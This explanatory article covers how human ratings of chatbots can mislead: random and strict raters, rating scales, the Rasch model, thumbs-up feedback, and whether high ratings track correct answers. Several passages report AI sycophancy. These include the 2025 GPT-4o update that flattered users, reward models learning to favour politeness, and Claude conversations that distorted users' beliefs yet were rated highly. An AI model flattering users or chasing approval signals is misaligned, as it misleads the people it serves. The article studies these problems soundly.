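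These were pairwise votes, so the five-place shifts don't carry over directly to average scores. Random votes pull every model's win rate towards 50 percent, which by itself should narrow the gaps between models without reordering them. The three models appeared in less than 10 percent of the votes combined, so chance probably explains much of the movement between closely ranked models.

Random ratings on a 1-to-5 scale pull averages towards 3. Suppose attentive raters give one chatbot an average of 4.4 and another 4.2. If 10 percent of each chatbot's raters click at random, the averages fall to 4.26 and 4.08, and the order stays the same. But if 20 percent of the first chatbot's raters and 5 percent of the second's click at random, the averages become 4.12 and 4.14, and the second chatbot ranks higher. Publishers can reduce this risk by having the same people rate both chatbots, or by recruiting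 and checking both groups of raters in the same way.

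## Strict and lenient raters

Attentive raters can also distort a comparison, because they use the scale differently. Severity is a rater's tendency to score lower than others for the same quality, and leniency is the tendency to score higher. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) also describes two response styles. Raters with central tendency keep to the middle of the scale, for example using only 3, 4 and 5 out of 7, while extreme responders favour the ends.

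In a hypothetical case, typical raters would give chatbot A a 4 and chatbot B a 3. A strict rater, who scores one point low, sees only A and gives it a 3. A lenient rater, who scores one point high, sees only B and gives it a 4. The published averages then put B a point ahead, even though typical raters would score A a point higher.

Response styles can reverse a ranking too. Suppose typical raters would give one chatbot a 5 and another a 4. If a rater with central tendency gives the first a 4 and an extreme responder gives the second a 5, the worse chatbot ranks higher.

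Differences of this size occur even among professionals. A chapter by Thomas Eckes in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) analyses a German test in which 18 trained specialists scored essays by 307 candidates on a four-level scale from 2 to 5. After adjustment for the essays each specialist received, the strictest averaged 3.00 and the most lenient 4.23. Correcting for severity changed the final level of 53 candidates, about one in six. One of them was scored by the two strictest raters and averaged 4.33, which rounds to level 4. The corrected score was 4.84, which rounds to level 5.

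### Standardising each rater's scores

A common remedy is to convert each rater's scores into z-scores:

z = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation.

A z-score of 1 means that an answer scored one standard deviation above that rater's own average. *ELQA* (2022), a collection of questions and answers about English, used z-scores because some raters may be more generous than others even when they rank the answers in the same order. Each rater scored five answers to a question, three from AI systems and two from people, so a generous rater raised the scores of all five sources.

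The method fails for A and B. Suppose the strict rater gives three of A's answers 2, 3 and 4, and the lenient rater gives three of B's answers 3, 4 and 5. Both sets of scores become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so both chatbots average zero. Standardising removes the effect of the raters' severity, but it also removes the real difference between the chatbots. The method works only if every rater receives answers of about the same average quality.

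Percentiles have the same weakness. *ReasonEdit* (2026), a paper on judging AI image edits, replaces each score with its percentile among that rater's own scores, because 1-to-5 ratings don't follow the bell curve that z-scores suit best. But the strict rater's middle score for A and the lenient rater's middle score for B would have the same percentile, so the chatbots would tie again.

Even if every rater sees both chatbots being compared, the other chatbots in the test can affect the result. A rater who also scores a terrible chatbot has a lower average, which raises the z-scores of the other chatbots they rate. In *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, Knowles ran simulations with real ratings from a machine-translation competition and found that very good or very bad systems could change the ranking. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025),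 two systems would have ranked higher on raw scores than on standardised ones, although that alone doesn't show which ranking was right.

Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly. In their simulations, z-scores helped most in studies that didn't follow their other advice, such as having the same person rate every system. If the strict and lenient raters had both scored A and B, the strict rater would have given A a 3 and B a 2, and the lenient rater would have given A a 5 and B a 4. A would have averaged 4 and B 3, with no need for correction.

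### Shared reference answers

When nobody can rate everything, a few shared answers can show how strict each rater is. Suppose the strict rater gives a third answer a 2 and the lenient rater gives it a 4. The strict rater is therefore two points harsher. Adding two points to A's score of 3 makes it 5 on the lenient rater's scale, where B has a 4, so A is again one point ahead.

This restores the difference but not the original scores. To recover those, a publisher needs to know how typical raters would score the shared answer. If the publisher assumes that these two raters are typical on average, it can add a point to the strict rater's scores and subtract one from the lenient rater's, which returns A to 4 and B to 3.

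Individual ratings are noisy, so one shared answer is seldom enough to compare two raters. If a rater's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.7, the estimated gap between two raters has a standard error of about 1 point with one shared answer and 0.3 with ten. The shared answers should also vary in quality. Perfect answers don't reveal leniency, because even a lenient rater can't score them above 5.

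Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, with 11,143 crowd workers who rated social media comments. Each worker received 26 comments, six of them from a shared reference set that ranged from supportive speech to calls for genocide. Each of the other comments went to four workers. These overlaps connected all the workers in one network, so the researchers could compare two people who had no comments in common. In the German test, one rater connected the other 17 by scoring two essays from each of their piles.

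### Training with sample answers

Publishers can also try to reduce differences in severity before rating starts. Raters study sample answers that experts have already scored, ideally at least one for each level. They then score practice answers and discuss where their scores differ from the experts' scores. For the physics problem, a sample scored 5 might reach the correct 2 metres per second squared with clear working, while a sample scored 1 might be equally well written but multiply where it should divide.

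Written descriptions of the levels serve a similar purpose. In OpenAI's ratings of AI summaries, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed, a summary that included anything that was not in the original article could get at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy. A rule like this stops lenient raters from excusing small invented details.

Raters can disagree widely even after training. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 people scored Korean-language AI answers from 1 to 5. They received written criteria, a sample answer worth 5 and half an hour of training, but two people's scores for the same answer still differed by more than two points in 17.1 percent of cases. Sample answers for the lower scores might also have helped them agree.

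The German essay raters were extensively trained specialists, but their severity still varied widely. The Council of Europe chapter concludes that training can make each rater more consistent, but that statistics must correct the remaining differences between raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, however, cite research in which large differences were not common within the large pools of career raters that testing companies employ. Crowd workers who rate chatbots for an hour are unlikely to get that much practice.

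Pressure to agree can also make ratings worse. Raters may focus on superficial features that are easy to agree on, such as whether an answer includes a source, without checking whether the source supports the answer.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model estimates the quality of the answers and the severity of the raters together. It extends the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, and John Linacre published it in 1989. Its simplest form for a single question is

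log[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = quality − severity − threshold k.

P(k) is the probability that a rater gives score k, and log is the natural logarithm. The left side compares two neighbouring scores, such as 4 and 3. Better answers make the higher score more likely, and stricter raters make it less likely. The threshold measures how hard it is to move up to score k. When quality minus severity equals the threshold for 4, a 3 and a 4 are equally likely. All the terms are measured in logits.

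The model resembles the ordinal regression described earlier, but it adds a severity for each rater and compares neighbouring scores. It doesn't require raters to agree. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* describes each rater as an independent expert with a particular severity, not a "scoring machine".

In a constructed example, an answer has a quality of 1, a strict rater has a severity of 1, and the thresholds for scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are −2, −1, 1 and 2. Quality minus severity is 0, so a 2 is e² = 7.39 times as likely as a 1, and a 3 is e¹ = 2.72 times as likely as a 2. A 4 is e⁻¹ = 0.37 times as likely as a 3, and a 5 is e⁻² = 0.14 times as likely as a 4. Giving a score of 1 a weight of 1 makes the five weights 1, 7.39, 20.09, 7.39 and 1, for a total of about 36.9. The probability of a 4 is 7.39 / 36.9, or 20 percent.

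| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (severity 1) | 3% | 20% | 54% | 20% | 3% | 3.0 |
| Average (severity 0) | 0% | 5% | 40% | 40% | 15% | 3.6 |
| Lenient (severity −1) | 0% | 1% | 15% | 42% | 42% | 4.2 |

In practice, software works backwards from the ratings to find the qualities, severities and thresholds that make those ratings most probable, usually with the average severity set to zero. A publisher can then report a fair score, which is the expected rating from a rater of average severity. In the example, the fair score is 3.6, whoever rated the answer.

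This version corrects for severity but not for response styles. Researchers can account for both by estimating separate thresholds for each rater. A rater with thresholds of −4, −2, 2 and 4, for example, is less likely to give extreme scores. If that rater has average severity, the chance of a 3 for the same answer rises from 40 to 70 percent, and the chance of a 5 falls from 15 to 1 percent. *VetScore* (2026) uses separate thresholds to combine people's judgments of how harmful claims in veterinary answers could be. Researchers have also looked for central tendency with infit, a statistic that measures how far a rater's scores depart from the model's predictions, but Jin and Eckes (2022) found it unsuitable for this.

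Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings of news summaries from OpenAI's 2020 research. Fifteen trained people had scored summaries from 19 sources, most of them AI models, on four seven-point scales. On the raw averages, T5 was the best of the AI models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries.

The researchers attribute the change to strict and lenient raters, but the evidence is inconclusive. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a strict rater should have lowered every system's score by a similar amount. The researchers also fitted the model separately for each system, so zero may not mean the same quality across systems. They call their results a proof of concept.

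### When the levels don't work

The thresholds can also show whether raters use the levels as intended. On a scale that works well, each threshold is higher than the one before, and each score is the most likely one over some range of quality. Thresholds that are out of order are called disordered. Suppose the thresholds for 3 and 4 in the example were swapped, to 1 and −1. A 3 would then be more likely than a 2 only when quality minus severity is above 1, and more likely than a 4 only when it is below −1. Both conditions can't hold at once, so a 3 would never be the most likely score. When quality minus severity is 0, a 3 would have a 14 percent chance, and a 2 and a 4 would each have a 38 percent chance.

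On a trust scale, this could happen if raters tend to take a side and seldom choose "neither agree nor disagree". Researchers often respond by merging levels. But according to the Council of Europe chapter, the mathematics doesn't require ordered thresholds, so disorder is a warning and not proof that the scores are useless. It is also useful to check whether the average estimated quality of the answers rises with each score.

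*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, August 2026) examined thresholds and severity in the hate speech ratings that Kennedy and colleagues had collected. In this study, a rater with high severity is less likely than others to call a comment hateful. In the full collection, 11,143 crowd workers rated 50,070 comments on ten questions. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine AI models answer the same questions about up to 5,990 of the comments.

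The paper plots people's severity as a smooth curve without giving its range or standard deviation, so it doesn't show how far apart typical workers were. Kennedy and colleagues had already estimated that 94 percent of the variation in the workers' measured severity reflected real differences rather than estimation error. All nine AI models had lower severity than the median person, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. Their severities ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B.

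The study's most relevant finding for rating scales is that AI raters can agree well on a scale whose levels don't work. The table compares this finding with what the paper reports about people, using Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement.

| Question | People's alpha | AI models' alpha | Levels kept for people | AI models' thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.779 | 0.860 | 5 of 5 | In order |
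| Insult | 0.724 | 0.842 | 4 of 5 | One step out of order |
| Violence | 0.697 | 0.758 | 2 of 5 | No overall order |
| Genocide | 0.640 | 0.547 | 2 of 5 | No overall order |

Sachdeva and Boudol highlight the violence question, although its alpha of 0.758 is below the 0.80 that Krippendorff advised for firm conclusions. The insult question's alpha is above 0.80, but only one of its steps is out of order. Sachdeva and Boudol also calculated alpha on just 70 comments and the thresholds on the larger set, so the two measures don't describe exactly the same ratings.

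The human ratings had problems with their levels too. To make the scale work for people, researchers had to merge levels on eight of the ten questions, reducing five of those to two levels. The paper doesn't report people's thresholds before the merging, so it is less clear how strongly people could agree while using the original levels badly.

Raters who all skip the 3 can still agree perfectly, but they are using a scale with one level fewer than the form shows. Raters can also agree because they are equally strict. In the German test, the two strictest raters gave the same level to 12 of the 20 essays they both scored, one of the highest rates for any pair, but both scored the candidates lower than the other raters did.

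### Limits of the correction

The Rasch model can't solve the original case of A and B without shared answers. If we raise both A's quality and the strict rater's severity by 1, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the probability of every score. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether A is good and its rater strict, or A is mediocre and its rater average. A third person who rates both chatbots would link the two sets of ratings, as would a chain of people who rate some of the same answers.

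The model also needs enough ratings from each person. The Council of Europe chapter suggests at least 30 per rater for reasonably stable estimates, and at least 10 for each level of the scale. Estimating separate thresholds for each rater requires even more, because each person then needs about 10 ratings at every level. A crowd worker who rates only five answers provides too little information for a dependable correction.

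The basic model is also limited because it gives each rater a single severity. A nurse might be strict about medical answers but lenient about poems, and comparing raters on shared poems would not reveal this. In the German test, the raters' severity depended on what they were judging. Of 54 combinations of a rater and a criterion, such as language or completeness, 10 departed clearly from the model's predictions, whereas chance alone would produce two or three. Researchers can add a term for each combination of rater and topic, but they then need shared answers on every topic.

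A rater's severity can also change during a session. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) warns that a rating may depend on what the rater has just seen, so an average answer could score higher after several bad ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends monitoring raters for drift. A publisher can check for drift by spreading the shared answers throughout the session.

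The model measures each rater's severity relative to the others, so it doesn't correct a bias common to all of them. If every rater is a point too lenient, the model still sets the average severity to zero and leaves their scores unchanged. Scores from outside experts for some of the shared answers could reveal the error, provided the experts don't have the same bias.

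## Thumbs up and thumbs down from users

A publisher can correct for strict and lenient raters only if some of them rate the same answers. Chatbot users seldom do, because they rate replies to their own questions. Many products ask them only for a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Developers summarise the result as a positivity rate, the share of all thumbs that are up. If users give 160 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down, the positivity rate is 160 / 200, or 80 percent.

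When someone rates a reply by Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, the company receives the full text of the conversation. But a thumb doesn't include a reason. A thumbs down on a physics answer with a multiplication error could mean that the user noticed the error, or only that they found the explanation too long. A thumb also doesn't show how strongly the user feels, so a mildly pleased user counts as much as one who has just saved a day's work. And most positivity rates leave out everyone who pressed neither button, including people who gave up and closed the window.

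### How response rates change the result

Suppose three chatbots, F, G and H, each give 10,000 answers. F and G satisfy their users 80 percent of the time and H 60 percent, but their users differ in how likely they are to click thumbs up or thumbs down.

| | Chatbot F | Chatbot G | Chatbot H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying answers | 8,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Unsatisfying answers | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
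| Satisfied users who press up | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Dissatisfied users who press down | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Thumbs up | 80 | 160 | 180 |
| Thumbs down | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Positivity rate | 50% | 80% | 82% |

F and G are equally good, but their positivity rates are 30 points apart. H is worse than both and has the highest rate. If satisfied users only press up and dissatisfied users only press down,

thumbs up / thumbs down = (satisfied / dissatisfied) × (response rate of satisfied users / response rate of dissatisfied users).

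For H, this is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. A publisher knows the left side of the equation but usually doesn't know either factor on the right. If the positivity rate is 80 percent, the left side is 4. If satisfied users are twice as likely to respond as dissatisfied ones, the chatbot satisfied 67 percent of its users. If they are half as likely, it satisfied 89 percent.

Collecting more thumbs doesn't solve this. The Wilson bound accounts for a small sample, but it assumes that the people who responded are typical of everyone else. Users rated only 200 of G's 10,000 answers. Without assumptions about the other 9,800, the share of satisfying answers could be anywhere from 1.6 to 99.6 percent.

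A high response rate narrows this range. Franklin's *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system* describes an American home services platform with 100,759 completed jobs and 69,971 customer ratings. If each rating was for a different job, customers rated about 69 percent of the jobs. If 90 percent of those ratings had been positive, the share of all jobs with a satisfied customer would have been between 62 and 93 percent. Chatbot users are unlikely to rate answers that often, since they may ask dozens of questions in one sitting.

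Anthropic warns that people who rate Claude may not be typical of its users. The company also expects them to rate conversations that stand out as very helpful or very bad, so its feedback data probably contain too many of both, and the two excesses would cancel out only by chance. The mix can also change as models improve, because fewer users complain about basic failures and other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the feedback. A positivity rate can therefore change from year to year partly because different people are responding or because they are rating different kinds of conversation.

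A publisher could reduce the problem by asking a random sample of users for a rating and reporting how many declined. It could at least print the number of chatbot answers next to the number of ratings.

### What the buttons lead people to report

The design of the feedback buttons affects who uses them and for what. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features, including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Amazon's shopping assistant. The study was a joint project of the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and the online marketplace eBay. Eight of the products had no way to give feedback on the AI. The other 32 almost always asked for negative feedback but asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail.

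Some products accepted both thumbs up and thumbs down on their websites but only thumbs down on phones. If a publisher combined the website and phone ratings, the positivity rate would fall as users moved to phones, even if the answers stayed the same. Other products hid the buttons until the user hovered over the answer or held a finger on it, so probably only the most motivated users left ratings.

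The researchers then had 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and legal experts, assess 12 of the feedback tools. Each employee judged three tools on 11 criteria, such as how easy the buttons were to find. Finally, the researchers built a prototype and tested it with 13 eBay users. Each user imagined a problem with an AI feature, such as a biased or inaccurate answer, and showed how they would report it.

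Participants readily chose the thumbs when an answer was unhelpful or irrelevant. For problems they considered more serious, such as a potentially harmful answer, some searched the menus for a reporting option or a link to customer support instead, and some wanted to tell the chatbot itself. This was most common among people who took the thumbs for a simple vote and didn't realise that pressing one would open a form for details. Adding a flag beside the thumbs did not clearly solve the problem, because some participants couldn't tell how it differed from a thumbs down.

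A harmful answer may lead to a complaint without adding a thumbs down, so a publisher that wants its trust summary to count serious failures also needs the reports from menus and customer support. The feedback forms attached to the thumbs can miss these failures too. All the products that offered a list of reasons included quality problems such as inaccuracy, but only some included harm, bias or offensive content, and not always where users would see them first.

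Participants also disagreed about what they were rating. Even when the screen showed a single AI-generated item, some thought they were rating that item and others thought they were rating the whole feature. Interpretations varied even more when a reply combined text with recommended products. A thumbs down could then mean that the text was wrong or that the user disliked the products.

The study had 13 participants, all eBay users aged 36 to 70, so it can't show how common these reactions are. The researchers had also asked them to report a problem, so it can't show how many people would do so unprompted. But it does show that reasonable people can read the same two buttons differently, which makes a simple count of thumbs up and thumbs down hard to interpret.

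### Thumbs compared with stars

Frik and colleagues also showed participants alternatives to thumbs, including a five-star scale, but they mostly preferred the thumbs. They found the purpose of the stars unclear, and one complained of "too many shades of gray". Some of the eBay employees also thought five levels might be too precise for the question. These are opinions about convenience, though, and the study did not test which format reflects the answers more accurately.

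Thumbs have a clear statistical advantage because a scale with two levels has only one step. The positivity rate is therefore a valid average without any assumption that steps are equal. But a strict user may still give a thumbs down to an answer that a lenient user would approve of.

Thumbs ratings lose detail. Chatbots A and B, the earlier constructed pair that both averaged 4.0, each had 16 ratings of 4 or 5. A's other four ratings were 3s and B's were 1s. Suppose that everyone who gave a 4 or 5 presses up and everyone who gave a 1 presses down. B's positivity rate is then 80 percent. A's is also 80 percent if its four neutral raters press down, but 100 percent if they press nothing. A reader cannot see in either case that B had three times as many 5s as A.

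Less detail can sometimes make ratings fairer. *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality*, a 2025 paper in *Nature*, examined customers' ratings of human workers on a home-services platform before and after it replaced five stars with thumbs up and thumbs down. Before the change, white workers were 3.9 percentage points more likely than non-white workers to receive five stars, according to Rice Business. The Institute for Gender and the Economy gives the average ratings as 4.79 for white workers and 4.72 for non-white workers. The platform used ratings to calculate pay, so this small gap affected income, and non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. After the change, the researchers no longer found a racial gap in either ratings or income.

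*A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* offers an explanation for why thumbs ratings showed less racial bias than star ratings. A biased customer can take one star off for good work and still feel that the rating is positive, but with thumbs the customer has to decide whether the work was good or bad. A simpler possibility is that the bias remained but thumbs were too coarse to record it, since a customer who would have given one worker five stars and another four could give both a thumbs up.

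The researchers' online experiments support their explanation. They told some participants using five stars to focus only on whether the work was good or bad. Among people with stronger racist beliefs, those given this instruction rated non-white workers more favourably than those without it. The format may therefore matter partly because it changes the question people ask themselves, and a publisher could get some of the benefit by wording its question more clearly.

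The researchers studied only male workers and call for further tests in other settings. Someone who dislikes AI, or a particular AI company, could plausibly take a star off a correct answer in the same way, but this study can't show whether thumbs up or down ratings would prevent that.

### When users press the thumbs

Meta has examined how well thumbs would work as a training signal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a language model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users chat with these characters mainly for entertainment and companionship. The thumbs are emoji reactions that users add to a character's latest message.

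The researchers trained models to predict what a user would do after a reply, such as give a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, the thumbs-up predictions correlated strongly with the scores of their main reward model, which had learned from trained annotators' choices between replies. The two also gave similar results in comparisons of chatbot versions. This is evidence that thumbs contain useful information about quality, at least for this kind of chat. But the researchers decided against using the predictions directly as a reward because they found four biases.

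One problem with thumbs ratings is delayed feedback. Users often leave a helpful clarifying question unrated and react only when they get a concrete answer. A model trained on their ratings therefore learns to favour long replies over clarifying questions. If a user asks for help with a train journey, the best reply may be to ask which day they want to travel, but the user gives the thumbs up to the timetable that follows.

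Users typically give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when thanks, compliments and good wishes are common. The model can also learn to score this politeness highly, even if it isn't why users gave the thumbs up, and a chatbot trained to maximize those scores would then become more flattering.

The third bias comes from differences between tasks. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the prediction model could do well by identifying the task, regardless of the reply's quality. These differences can also distort comparisons between chatbots. If a hypothetical chatbot J does better than K at both tasks, but K's users do more role-play, K could still get the higher overall rating if role-play attracts more positive reactions.

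| | Chatbot J | Chatbot K |
|---|---|---|
| Positivity rate for role-play | 92% | 90% |
| Positivity rate for images | 64% | 60% |
| Share of thumbs from role-play | 30% | 80% |
| Overall positivity rate | 72% | 84% |

K leads by 12 points overall although it is worse at both tasks. The publisher could show the tasks separately or give them equal weight, and equal weight would put J ahead by 78 to 75 percent. Either option requires the publisher to record what each conversation was about.

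Finally, the models' predictions relied too heavily on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier messages and too little on the latest reply. A poor answer to a satisfied user could therefore get a better score than a good answer to someone the chatbot had annoyed earlier.

Nie and colleagues do not say how large each bias was, and people may use emoji reactions to a fictional character differently from feedback buttons under a factual answer. The researchers kept the thumbs-up predictions in a smaller role, to help choose good replies for training. They also cite version 12 as a reason for caution. It beat its predecessor in more than 70 percent of comparisons by a reward model, but users engaged with it less.

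### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. During training, several reward signals contribute to a score for the model's replies, and the balance between them shapes its behaviour. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable replies, so the ratings probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse.

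The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI didn't notice this before release, partly because its final checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The results of its other automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it.

Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they didn't specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers rather than their impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call". It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version.

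OpenAI's explanation is more cautious than the common claim that thumbs ratings ruined the model. The company suspects a combination of changes, including some that affected how the model used memory and newer data. It didn't report testing the same update without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that data contributed. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

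The A/B test is more troubling for anyone who publishes ratings. OpenAI had used user approval to help train the model, and the same kind of approval helped persuade the company to release it. If users reward agreement, a more agreeable model will get more thumbs up, and a second round of ratings won't reveal the mistake. The expert testers were useful because they were not judging replies to their own personal problems.

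### Approval of potentially harmful conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in a much larger set of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They studied disempowerment potential, their term for the risk that a conversation will distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own values or lead them to act against those values. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's unfounded belief that neighbours are spying on them, call a partner "toxic" after hearing one side of an argument, or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

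The researchers had an AI model classify over 500,000 rated conversations with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher positivity rate than the overall rate for all three kinds: distorted beliefs, distorted value judgments and distorted actions. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it doesn't seem to arise merely because people rate conversations about some subjects, such as relationships, more generously.

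The results changed when the conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened.

| Type of distortion | Positivity rate when there was a potential for harm | Positivity rate when there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above the overall rate | Above the overall rate |
| Value judgments | Above the overall rate | Well below the overall rate |
| Actions | Above the overall rate | Well below the overall rate |

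The definitions account for much of the contrast, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that people approve of bad advice until they see the consequences. A conversation normally counted as actual harm to someone's values or actions only if the user expressed regret, resentment or a similar reaction, so the low ratings are hardly surprising. Distorted beliefs required no regret, and those users continued to give high ratings, since someone who has come to believe a false theory has no reason to give a thumbs down.

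The study also can't show that users liked the harmful part of the reply. Users rated whole conversations with a thumbs up or down, and the researchers didn't have the same people's ratings of a safer reply. A lonely user might have been just as pleased with a warm answer that questioned their suspicions. Sharma and colleagues argue only that the ratings should have been lower if users had noticed disempowerment and disliked it.

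The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and serves as a reward in training. This one had been trained to score helpful, honest and harmless replies highly. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 test conversations, kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each. Selecting the replies that the preference model scored highest did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones. A developer can therefore avoid the strong preference for disempowering replies that the raw thumbs ratings suggest, but this model offered little protection against such replies.

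In a separate sample of about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, Anthropic found severe potential for distorted beliefs in only about 1 in 1,300. Even if all those users had given a thumbs down, the overall positivity rate would barely have changed, so a publisher who wants to warn readers about this kind of harm has to look for it directly.

### What a thumbs down can add

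Users can also notice mistakes that AI systems miss. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much users' complaints help a model correct its answers. Most of the feedback in the study was written, but one condition closely resembled a thumbs down.

The researchers started with 500 difficult questions, mostly on subjects such as programming and mathematics, and answers from OpenAI's o3 model. They used another model to create four faulty versions of each answer, each with a different kind of error, such as reversed cause and effect or a missing crucial detail. A larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a smaller one (Qwen3-8B) then tried to improve these 2,000 faulty answers, with or without simulated user feedback. For part of this set, the researchers also varied how much the feedback revealed.

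| Feedback given to the model | Errors fixed by the larger model | Errors fixed by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling the models only that the answer was wrong helped the larger one fix 3.4 percentage points more errors and the smaller one 10.3. An explanation helped much more, which is a good reason to show a comment box after users click a thumb. Real thumbs-down ratings are less reliable than the simulated ones in this experiment, where every answer contained an error, because users also give a thumbs down to correct answers they dislike.

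The researchers therefore also collected written complaints from real conversations. An AI model judged that only 47.9 percent of the feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question. Much of the rest was personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. With 1,000 examples of the widely applicable feedback, the larger model fixed 89 percent of the problems, compared with 70 percent without feedback. The smaller one fixed 53 percent, compared with 26 percent. These figures are less certain than those for the inserted errors because the AI judge that decided whether each problem had been fixed agreed less with human checkers. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was only 0.24 for the real conversations, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors.

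A strong AI judge, which did not see the feedback, compared pairs of answers in which only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem. For inserted errors, it preferred the corrected answer 54.6 percent of the time when the larger model had written both versions and 80.9 percent when the smaller one had. For real complaints, the figures were 34 and 54 percent. Otherwise, it chose the uncorrected answer or called a tie. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge tended to reward changes in style and could miss the correction the user had asked for.

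A publisher that replaces user feedback with AI grading may therefore miss real errors. The positivity rate also discards much of this information, since a complaint about a dangerous mistake lowers it as much as one about a recipe that wasn't vegan. To tell them apart, someone has to read the conversations that got a thumbs down and check the answers.

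## Whether high ratings mean trustworthy answers

Checking the answers is the most direct way to find out whether high ratings go with correct answers. A publisher who presents high ratings as a reason to trust a chatbot assumes that raters judged the quality they were asked about, could detect errors, and saw answers similar to the ones readers will get. If any of these assumptions is false, a chatbot can score well without deserving trust.

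### Counting the correct answers at each rating

In a constructed example, crowd workers rate the accuracy of 200 answers from 1 to 5, and experts then check every answer.

| Rating | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 150 | 105 | 70% |
| 1 to 3 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All | 200 | 130 | 65% |

The ratings carry some information, because highly rated answers are correct more often than the others, by 20 percentage points. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap this large with this many answers, though the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 36 points. But 30 percent of the highly rated answers are wrong, and 45 of the 70 wrong answers got a 4 or 5. The chatbot is correct 65 percent of the time overall, and a high rating raises the chance that an answer is correct only to 70 percent.

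The table doesn't show whether the workers trusted the answers too much, because a 4 doesn't stand for any particular chance of being correct. To measure trust calibration, researchers can ask raters for a percentage instead. They sort the answers into groups by these estimates and compare each group's average estimate with the share of its answers that are correct:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of the answers × gap between average estimate and share correct).

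Suppose the workers gave the 150 answers an average chance of 85 percent and the other 50 an average of 55 percent. These estimates are 15 and 5 points too high, so the workers are overconfident. Their calibration error is 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 5 = 12.5 points.

Raters can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone pick out the correct answers. If they gave every answer a 65 percent chance of being correct, their calibration error would be zero, but every answer would have the same rating. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with a statistic called AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. With the answers split into the two groups in the table, the AUC is 0.58.

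### How well people detect errors

Real raters have done about as well as the workers in this example. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people 40 questions each, with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. Users normally don't see these probabilities.

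| Model | Type of question | People's AUC | AUC of the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.59 | 0.78 |

People did only slightly better than guessing, and on the multiple-choice questions they were mostly overconfident. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), but its models date from 2022 to 2024. The researchers also chose questions that covered the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time. People might find it easier to spot errors in everyday subjects.

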